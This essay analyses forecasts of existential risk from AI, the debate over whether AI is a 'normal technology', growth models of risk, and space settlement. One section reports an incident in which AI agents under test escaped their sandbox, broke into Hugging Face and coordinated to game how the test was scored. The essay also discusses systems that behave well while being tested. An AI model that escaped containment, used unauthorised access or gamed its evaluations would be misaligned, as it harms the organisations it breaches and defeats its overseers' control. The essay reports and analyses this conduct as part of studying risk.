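| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | – | 5% |
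| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | – | 10% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | – | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 15% | 10% |

All these figures except Ord's are medians. Even the lowest total, the superforecasters' 1 per cent, is about a hundred times the tightest upper bound on natural risk. If that figure is anywhere near right, premise 1 holds in the sense that we face far more risk than our ancestors did. This does not settle whether the risk is high enough to dominate everyone's priorities, a question for which the difference between 1 per cent and one in six is important.

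The LEAP figure of 10 per cent applies only if progress is rapid, a condition newspapers could easily leave out. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2 and 10 per cent, the overall risk is between about 4 and 8 per cent. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and one reader of the announcement argued that the institute had misdescribed what those percentages mean.

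With rapid progress, the panel's median expert puts the risk at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. That implies a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. Experts therefore seem to expect some decline, as a bottleneck argument requires, but 0.1 per cent a year is still about 10 per cent a century, far above the "very low" risk in premise 2.

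### What the agents did in July 2026

LEAP stopped collecting forecasts in June 2026, so its figures do not reflect the most discussed evidence of the year. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about it, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr.

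OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to game it. Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

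Until then, people could reasonably dismiss some of the older warnings as speculation. In this case, hundreds of agents cooperated to pursue a goal by unauthorised means and got past a leading company's safeguards. A system can do damage in pursuit of a high score without being hostile to anyone.

To cause an existential catastrophe, the systems would also have to hold on to power after people noticed and tried to switch them off, and control enough of the physical world to make the loss permanent. The investigators found agents trying to beat a test, which is very different from trying to rule or kill people.

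How much the incident should change an estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely it was in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose someone put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent beforehand. If the break-in was twice as likely in the worlds that end badly, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 per cent. If careless testing made it almost as likely in the safe worlds, for a ratio of, say, 1.2 instead of 2, the estimate should rise only to about 5.9 per cent, and reasonable people could choose either ratio.

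An earlier experiment suggests that most people's estimates won't change much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. One of the best tests they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only about one point. The July break-in is weaker evidence than a positive result on that test would be.

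The incidents have changed the public mood. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. This is a view about policy that someone who put the risk at 2 per cent could easily share.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

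The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, since both transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge.

Their first argument is that a sudden leap in what AI can do in a laboratory would not produce an equally sudden change in the world. A new method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, because hospitals and regulators demand proof.

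Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An extremely clever AI may still have only the access that people give it. They expect much human work to consist of supervising AI, and engineers already have many ways to control powerful but unreliable systems, such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the classic story of misalignment, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones.

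Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. We have neither a record nor a tested theory for extinction by AI, so they consider a forecast of 1 in 10 to be a feeling expressed as a number. They do not claim that the risk is zero, and they recommend making society more resilient because this helps under many different assumptions. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure.

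The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. It says AI companies can also use AI to speed up their own research, where adoption isn't slowed by the habits of hospitals and factories. It also argues that a system that knew it was being tested might behave well in small jobs because it wanted to be given larger ones.

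Narayanan and Kapoor defended their view later that year in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*. They stressed that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects, and that the number of people who have tried a chatbot is a poor measure of how deeply it has changed their work. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, the two sides then agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds strong artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when anyone will build one.

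The Hugging Face break-in supports each side a little. The agents used access that nobody had given them, which weakens the argument that AI has only the power we grant. But the failure came early, did limited damage, and exposed faults that engineers can work on, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument will be weaker if such escapes continue after companies have had time to repair their defences. The trial-period argument seems to me the weakest part of their case, because it works well only for machines too stupid to recognise a test.

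Other sceptics question how AI could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A plague that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave some 800,000 people alive. A RAND Corporation scientist makes a similar case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). These arguments are a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than mass death, but they are less reassuring about a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

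### How the figures mislead

Many estimates apply only to a specific period, which readers often overlook. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two other estimates from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. It makes no sense to rank these three estimates, because they differ in the periods and conditions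 they assume.

Converting a risk by some date into a risk per century requires an assumption about the hazard rate. If it stayed constant, Hubinger's 10 per cent a decade would mean 65 per cent a century. If AI is a single step, the figure for the century might still be about 10 per cent. Anyone who puts a survey result into a formula that expects a constant risk per century has quietly chosen the first reading. (Thorstad's 20 per cent a century is an assumption made for the sake of argument and comes from no survey.)

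Combining estimates for separate risks is also difficult. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI dangers and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. Adding those chances gives an impossible total of over 180 per cent, while treating the dangers as independent gives at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes. But the same event could easily count as both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the chance could be much lower. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, which the experts never gave. Humanity has also recovered from events far worse than the study's threshold for a catastrophe, which was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses.

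The mistake is smaller with Ord's table. His separate entries add up to 19 per cent, or 17.8 per cent if the risks are independent, while his stated total is one in six, about 16.7 per cent. Overlap matters more when one danger can cause another. A virus designed by an AI would count under both AI and pandemics, and some LEAP forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

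Finally, a median does not show how much respondents disagreed. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports quartiles of 1 and 25 per cent around the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematicians put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought it low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to answer. An average of those replies would hide the disagreement and would have to leave out the third group.

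The wording of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts puts different versions of its question to different people, and its *FAQ* distinguishes the risk within a hundred years from the risk over all time. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for a version limited to catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, but 5 per cent for the general question. These medians are inconsistent, because the general question includes those catastrophes and others.

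Repetition can make a number look better supported than it is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their agreement on 10 per cent adds little evidence, since they learned from text full of other people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk within a decade was not unreasonable. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

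Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes asking members of the public about extinction by 2100 in two ways. Those who gave a percentage had a median of 5 per cent. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave about 1 in 15 million. Superforecasters are more used to thinking in odds, so their estimate of 1 per cent may be more reliable. But most estimates in the table came from people typing a percentage into a box, and some who answered 1 per cent may have meant only that they thought extinction very unlikely.

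## Whether wisdom, wealth or space settlement would end the danger

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply that, if AI progress is rapid, the yearly risk will roughly halve after 2050. Premise 2 requires a much steeper fall. Anyone who puts the risk at 20 per cent a century today and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards has to explain why it would fall by a factor of 200 and stay that low.

As Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*, the usual case for premise 1 makes this harder, because if new technology has made the world dangerous, newer technology should make it more dangerous. People who believe in a bottleneck therefore have to name something that will reduce the risk faster than our growing destructive power increases it. Before AI became the favourite answer, they usually named wisdom, wealth or the settlement of space.

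### Wisdom

Sagan warned that if we went on accumulating "only power and not wisdom", we would surely destroy ourselves. On this view the danger could be temporary, since our wisdom might catch up with our power. Ord agrees, and in *The Precipice* he describes a wiser humanity. He treats humanity as a single agent, still very young, that could acquire virtues of its own: prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity.

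Individuals don't seem to be growing much more patient or prudent, but Ord's argument doesn't require them to. A group can have qualities its members lack. For example, a country full of impatient people can run a pension fund that plans seventy years ahead. Better institutions could therefore make humanity wiser even if, as Sagan believed, human instincts hardly change.

Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should increase sharply, or how the increase would reduce the risk so far and so fast. Bostrom at least suggested in *Superintelligence* that, over this century, prejudice might recede and people might get used to thinking about remote probabilities and global risks. But he attributed this hope to "an optimist", and Thorstad considers such trends far too modest to end the dangerous period.

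Thorstad then estimates how much unity, one of Ord's virtues, could achieve. A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the full cost, but if it cares only about its own citizens, it counts only their share of the benefit. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people cared about everyone, it would count the benefit to twenty times as many people. Thorstad concludes that uniting humanity could make safety at most about twenty times as important to decision-makers, because many countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's population.

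In fact only China and India do. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, which gives a factor of roughly 24, and Russia has under 2 per cent, for a factor of more than 50. The argument from wisdom still fails with these corrected figures. A government that cares fifty times as much about safety will not make its citizens fifty times as safe, because it will take the cheapest and most effective precautions first.

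A better reply is that the calculation leaves out rivalry. Governments keep nuclear missiles mainly because other governments have them, not because they care too little about survival. A united world would have nobody to deter, so it could scrap its missiles without making anyone less secure, and the risk of nuclear war might fall by far more than a factor of twenty. The same goes for an arms race in any other weapon. Unity would do less to prevent accidents or to stop a small group from releasing a virus. A world government strong enough to prevent every arms race could itself become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

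Thorstad also doubts that governments can be much more patient than their voters, because he expects voters to reject any that are. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies have tried to do the same. He accepts that such reforms help, especially on climate change. Voters do tolerate independent central banks, which take a longer view of inflation than most politicians would. But voters can see the benefit of those banks within a few years, whereas most of the people who would benefit from existential safety do not exist yet.

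Even a very wise civilisation would have to stay wise to keep the risk low. If humanity behaved perfectly for ninety-nine centuries out of every hundred but faced a 20 per cent risk in the other one, its average risk would still be 0.2 per cent a century, twice the figure at the start of this section. Institutions decay, and people forget dangers they have not seen for several generations. Wisdom could well reduce the risk, but nobody has yet described a mechanism that would reduce it enough and keep it there.

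### Wealth

A society might also spend more on safety simply because it has become rich enough to do so. Economists have suggested that pollution follows this pattern. A poor country's air gets dirtier as it industrialises, but beyond a certain income people want clean air more than extra goods, and they pay for it. Pollution therefore rises and then falls as income grows, which is called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner argued in a paper that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

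His economy has two sectors. One produces consumption, C, which covers everything people enjoy for its own sake. The other produces safety, H, which might include vaccines, inspections and secure laboratories. Output in each sector depends on how many people work there and how good its technology is, and researchers can improve the technology of either. The hazard rate is

δC^ε H^(−β)

where δ is a constant, ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption grows by 1 per cent, and β is the percentage by which it falls when safety output grows by 1 per cent. The hazard therefore falls only when β times the growth rate of safety output exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, safety output has to grow more than twice as fast as consumption.

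A society that kept the same share of its people in each sector might never achieve this. Aschenbrenner argues that a sensible society would change the shares as it grew richer. Each further gain in consumption improves people's lives less, so they lose less by giving some up for safety. Their lives are also better, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Early on, people are poor enough to accept extra danger in return for growth, and the risk rises. Later, they move more and more workers and scientists into safety, and the risk falls towards zero.

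The risk falls only if the marginal value of consumption declines quickly enough and consumption doesn't add to the danger much faster than safety output reduces it. Aschenbrenner warns that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less. A society can move only so many workers into safety, so in the long run much of the reduction in risk has to come from better safety technology.

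Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Clancy puts the reasoning more cautiously in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Faster growth makes each of the next years more dangerous, but there may be fewer such years before people are rich enough to take safety seriously.

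### The later model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument with technology itself as the source of danger. A single number, A, stands for the level of technology and sets the most that people could consume. Society chooses what fraction of this, x, it will actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety by banning risky activities or paying for protection. Consumption is then C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

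δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α shows how steeply technology raises the hazard, and β shows how strongly sacrifice reduces it. Take α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their main example. If technology doubles and society makes no sacrifice, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption where it was, x falls to a half, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼. It has halved, although technology has become more dangerous.

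This works only if β is greater than α, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise, people could keep the hazard down only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, which would also ruin civilisation.

The willingness to make sacrifices also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1.5, their central estimate from the economic literature, a fourfold increase in consumption makes each additional unit only an eighth as valuable. At this value of γ, their formula for well-being gives the following figures, where consumption of 1 is the level at which life is only just worth living.

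| Consumption | Value of one more year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 9 (roughly today's level) | 4 |
| 16 | 6 |
| 100 | 18 |

At first, safety is worth so little compared with consumption that the best policy is to sacrifice no consumption for it, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, they start to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely, but only if γ is greater than 1.

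The reason is that people with a sensible policy balance the gain from consuming 1 per cent more against the extra risk this brings. The expected loss from that risk is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the whole future. When γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off while the gain from further consumption shrinks towards zero, so the hazard has to shrink too. When γ is below 1, the gain and the value of the future keep growing together, and the hazard settles at a constant level, which makes catastrophe certain in the end. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe, for the same reason that dividing a risk by two, then three, then four is too slow.

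Economists mostly put γ between 1 and 2, so the condition is plausible. But those estimates come from how people save, work and take ordinary financial risks. Using them here assumes that the same number describes how a society hundreds of times richer would value its own survival.

The example starts in 1949 and assumes growth of 2 per cent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year now, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. This looks like a bottleneck until one asks how long the decline takes. In the long run, the hazard shrinks at the yearly rate

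(β − α)(γ − 1)g / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. With the numbers in the example, that is 0.4 per cent a year, so the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. It would need about twelve centuries to fall from its peak to 0.1 per cent a century.

The model therefore supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3. Most people in the example still survive because the hazard starts fairly low, but the danger lasts a thousand years, which is not the brief adolescence that Sagan or Ord had in mind. If growth were ten times as fast, the hazard's decline would take little more than a century. Wealth could then end the danger soon enough, provided that the faster growth created no new danger.

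The model also provides a check on Thorstad's doubts about wisdom. With the same numbers, the hazard would fall about elevenfold if people cared twenty times as much about the future, or if they discounted it at 0.1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. That is well short of two hundredfold, which supports Thorstad. But wisdom and wealth reinforce each other. On these assumptions, a patient society would be as safe as an impatient one that had kept getting richer for another six hundred years.

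### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns the total risk over all time, not the risk in any one year. If X is the sum of the hazard over every future year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity then has to pass through every level, and each adds to X its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Moving faster shortens that time without changing the hazard at each level, so it lowers the total risk, as long as humanity eventually reaches a level that is safe.

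If humanity can never reach safety, the speed of technological progress does not change the eventual outcome, because catastrophe comes sooner or later. Halting progress leads to catastrophe whether or not safety is reachable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and would not survive repeating them forever.

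Adding a sensible policy strengthens the result, because the prospect of a richer future gives people more to lose and so makes them more careful now. The effect is still small in the example, where a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technological progress today would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result applies only to progress that speeds up everything relevant to the danger at once. If protection improves on a fixed schedule, faster progress elsewhere can be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk increases without limit and the chance of survival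 is zero. Real safety measures often depend on slow processes such as negotiating treaties, building trust and training inspectors.

The result also weakens when the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them, as in Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. The total risk then depends on how the yearly hazard responds to the pace of discovery. If doubling the pace doubles the hazard, the total risk stays the same because the danger lasts half as long, but if it quadruples the hazard, the total risk doubles. A good policy response can make speed safer than this suggests, because faster progress prompts more precautions. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their calculation favours precautions that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, over protective equipment, which has to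 be bought again for every laboratory.

If discovery were the only source of danger, the safest course would be to stop making discoveries. In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also allow for state risk, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. They now conclude that the pace of growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this pace may be finite, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

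This conclusion is much weaker than the old slogan. It rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but the present pace could still be several times too fast. It also has little bearing on a short pause on one technology, because the model's growth rate covers technology as a whole.

### Whether the later model answers Thorstad

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called Aschenbrenner's original model probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis. He softened this to "among the best" in the later paper. He raised three objections, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have fully answered only one.

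Thorstad objected that it is a mistake to blame consumption for the risk. People who fear a catastrophe this century mostly fear engineered diseases and AI, which become more dangerous as science advances, even if consumption doesn't grow. He added that a proof about consumption might not carry over to technology, because the economy uses technology to produce both goods and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their new model is robust to this criticism, and they are right, because the hump still appears when technology raises the hazard directly.

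They have not really dealt with his worry that safety technology can be dangerous too. His example is asteroids. With today's technology, extra workers could stockpile food but could not stop a large asteroid. Stopping one would require the ability to deflect it, and people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Ord thinks research into deflection could therefore do more harm than good.

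The later model's assumption that β is greater than α rules out this possibility, because it means new technology always makes it possible to be safer without being poorer. The model also allows society to reduce the hazard as far as it likes at any time by giving up enough consumption. That is reasonable for factory pollution but much less so for knowledge that cannot be unlearned, since a country could give up most of its wealth and still have its missiles.

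Nobody knows whether the assumption is true of AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan models a company that has to divide its computing power between stronger systems, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, the company has 30 months to cut the hazard of its most advanced system by a factor of 57 to stay under a fixed limit. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

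Thorstad's last and most damaging objection is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume somebody weighs all the costs and benefits for the whole world and acts on the answer. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion thread on the paper's first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also considered this assumption its main flaw. In reality, safety is a public good. A country that pays to prevent a pandemic protects everyone, so each country has a reason to let the others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates Aschenbrenner's result with the same reservation, that a failure to coordinate could prevent the shift towards safety.

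The history of pollution suggests that rich countries are slower to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. They cleaned up the smoke over their own cities long before they did much about carbon dioxide. Existential dangers are more like carbon dioxide than smoke in this respect. Thorstad accepts that growing wealth may still prevent the 10 to 20 degrees of warming that might threaten human survival, but not that it will prevent irresponsible damage.

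Spending on existential risk is consistent with either view. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars a year specifically on reducing it around 2020, or roughly a millionth of world output. But they argue that this figure leaves out the cost of regulation and of precautions people take for other reasons, and that the share has been rising, since hardly anyone three centuries ago had thought of the problem. Their model predicts a rising share, but the rise does not show that the share is anywhere near high enough.

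Competition can even reverse the effect of wealth. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build an AI as capable as people. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward. The extra resources can make the result more or less dangerous, depending on which side of a threshold the companies are on, because companies may spend them on care or on speed.

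Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that policy failure could overturn their conclusion, but only if it were severe and lasting. Such a failure does not seem remote when a few competitors create a danger that everybody shares. Their work answers the objection that premises 1 and 2 contradict each other. It shows that the hazard could fall even while technology grows more dangerous, but gives much less reason to expect that the hazard will fall.

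### Space settlement

The remaining argument is that spreading out, rather than behaving well, would protect humanity. Parfit expected the danger to ease once people had spread into space, because no single disaster could then kill everyone. Sagan argued the same in *Pale Blue Dot*, writing that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". Elon Musk gives this protection as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars, and Ćirković has argued that humanity has no other realistic hope of long-term survival.

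Of the three arguments, the one from space settlement gives the clearest reason why safety would be permanent. If each settlement has a 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, and these disasters are independent, the chance of losing both of two settlements in the same century is 4 per cent. With five settlements, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors always resettled the lost worlds, the risk would stay that low in every later century, even if people became no wiser or more generous.

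But this holds only if the settlements face independent risks. If just a tenth of the danger came from disasters that could strike every settlement at once, the chance of losing them all would remain about 2 per cent a century, however many there were. Thorstad argues that the dangers people fear most are of this kind. An asteroid hits one planet, but "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. A group determined to kill everyone with a virus could send it to Mars as well.

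By Ord's estimates, a space settlement that removed every natural risk would leave the total risk almost unchanged from one in six, at 16.7 per cent. Removing the risks from nuclear war and climate change too would lower it to about 16.5 per cent.

Thorstad is probably too dismissive about disease. A journey to Mars takes months with present rockets, long enough for most infections to become apparent on the way, and a colony could refuse landings if it heard of a plague on Earth. If settlements also removed the whole risk from engineered pandemics, Ord's estimate of the total risk would fall to about 13 per cent. That would be a real benefit, but most of the remaining risk would come from AI, and radio signals can carry software to Mars in minutes.

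Greater distances would help more. Ćirković observes that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in other star systems might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere, depending on its speed. A threat moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take a century to reach a settlement ten light years away, and a radio warning sent when it set out would arrive ninety years before it. If the threat moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the settlers would have about five weeks.

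Thorstad also objects that space settlement would come too late. A base on Mars that needed spare parts from Earth would not outlive it for long, and even a self-sufficient one would be within reach of most man-made dangers. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need more than four hundred years to reach the nearest star, and Thorstad expects that settling enough systems to be safe would take many millennia. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of lasting even one millennium.

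A defender of space settlement can reply that it doesn't have to end the dangerous period by itself. If better institutions or greater wealth first brought the risk down to 1 per cent a century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years. It could use that time to spread out, and distance would then make its safety permanent by protecting it against later lapses of wisdom. This reply is reasonable, but the defender has to give up the claim that distance would rescue us from the present danger, and must still explain why the risk would fall in the first place.

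Settlement could also create dangers. Thorstad mentions the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that expansion into space would make war more likely. Settlements must be independent to survive one another's mistakes, but independent settlements can become enemies. People who moved asteroids for mining would also have a weapon that could destroy a planet.

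## Whether advanced technology and AI would end the danger

Space settlement would come late and offer little protection against AI, so many people hope that AI, though it adds to the danger, will also end it. They have to answer Thorstad's objection that more powerful technology should bring more danger. Bostrom has given the best-known version of that worry.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey, for harmful and mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

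His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Physicists did not know a bomb would be this hard to make when they first thought of a chain reaction. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments could have closed the physics departments and confiscated the glass. But other people would have rediscovered the method, and some of them would have used it.

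The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

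Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so his hypothesis could be true even if no invention threatened an existential catastrophe. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

An invention could devastate the world in several ways, and they call for different protection:

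| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear submarines that an enemy can track | An authority that can restrain states |
| Very many people gain a little from acts that add up to disaster | Global warming several times as severe | An authority that can make every state enforce limits |
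| A new technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone shows it |

Stopping all invention would also work in theory. Bostrom dismisses it as unrealistic and says it would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate forever. Governments could still try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones, which would give humanity more time.

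Making people less destructive would reduce the danger only a little. If a new weapon let one person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, devastating the world could take anywhere from about a thousand attackers to just one. That range spans three factors of ten, and halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of one factor. If each factor of ten is equally likely, halving the number would prevent devastation in about one case in ten. Bostrom himself estimates that it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

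This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that it would cost 140 dollars a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty, or over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each made one attempt per century and a single success could end civilisation, the police would have to stop all but one attempt in 8 million to keep the risk at 0.1 per cent a century.

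On this view, mature technology doesn't end the danger by itself. An invention may remove a particular threat, but if no protective invention is possible, the threat is permanent unless institutions change. Premise 2 then depends on whether humanity makes those changes in time. Bostrom doubts that we can wait for a clear warning, because governments failed to remove the nuclear danger over several decades and the next warning might come only days in advance.

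### Shulman's reasons for optimism

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave seven reasons in a September 2022 comment, which the EA Forum reproduces in its entry on the time of perils. He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post that argued that new threats would keep appearing and that humanity could expect to last only another 8,200 years.

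| Shulman's reason | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect us from natural disasters | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop engineered diseases | No |
| Countries outside a nuclear war can survive a nuclear winter | No |
| Small local supply chains can regrow after a disruption | No, though automation would help |
| Space settlements survive local disasters | No |
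| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Yes |
| Stable policies last, for instance because AI police enforce treaties | Yes, in his example |

The reasons that don't need AI are sensible, and people have already begun to act on most of them. But like space settlement, these efforts would leave most of the risk Ord estimates, because its largest source is AI. Whether the risk falls to a very low level therefore depends mostly on the two reasons that involve AI.

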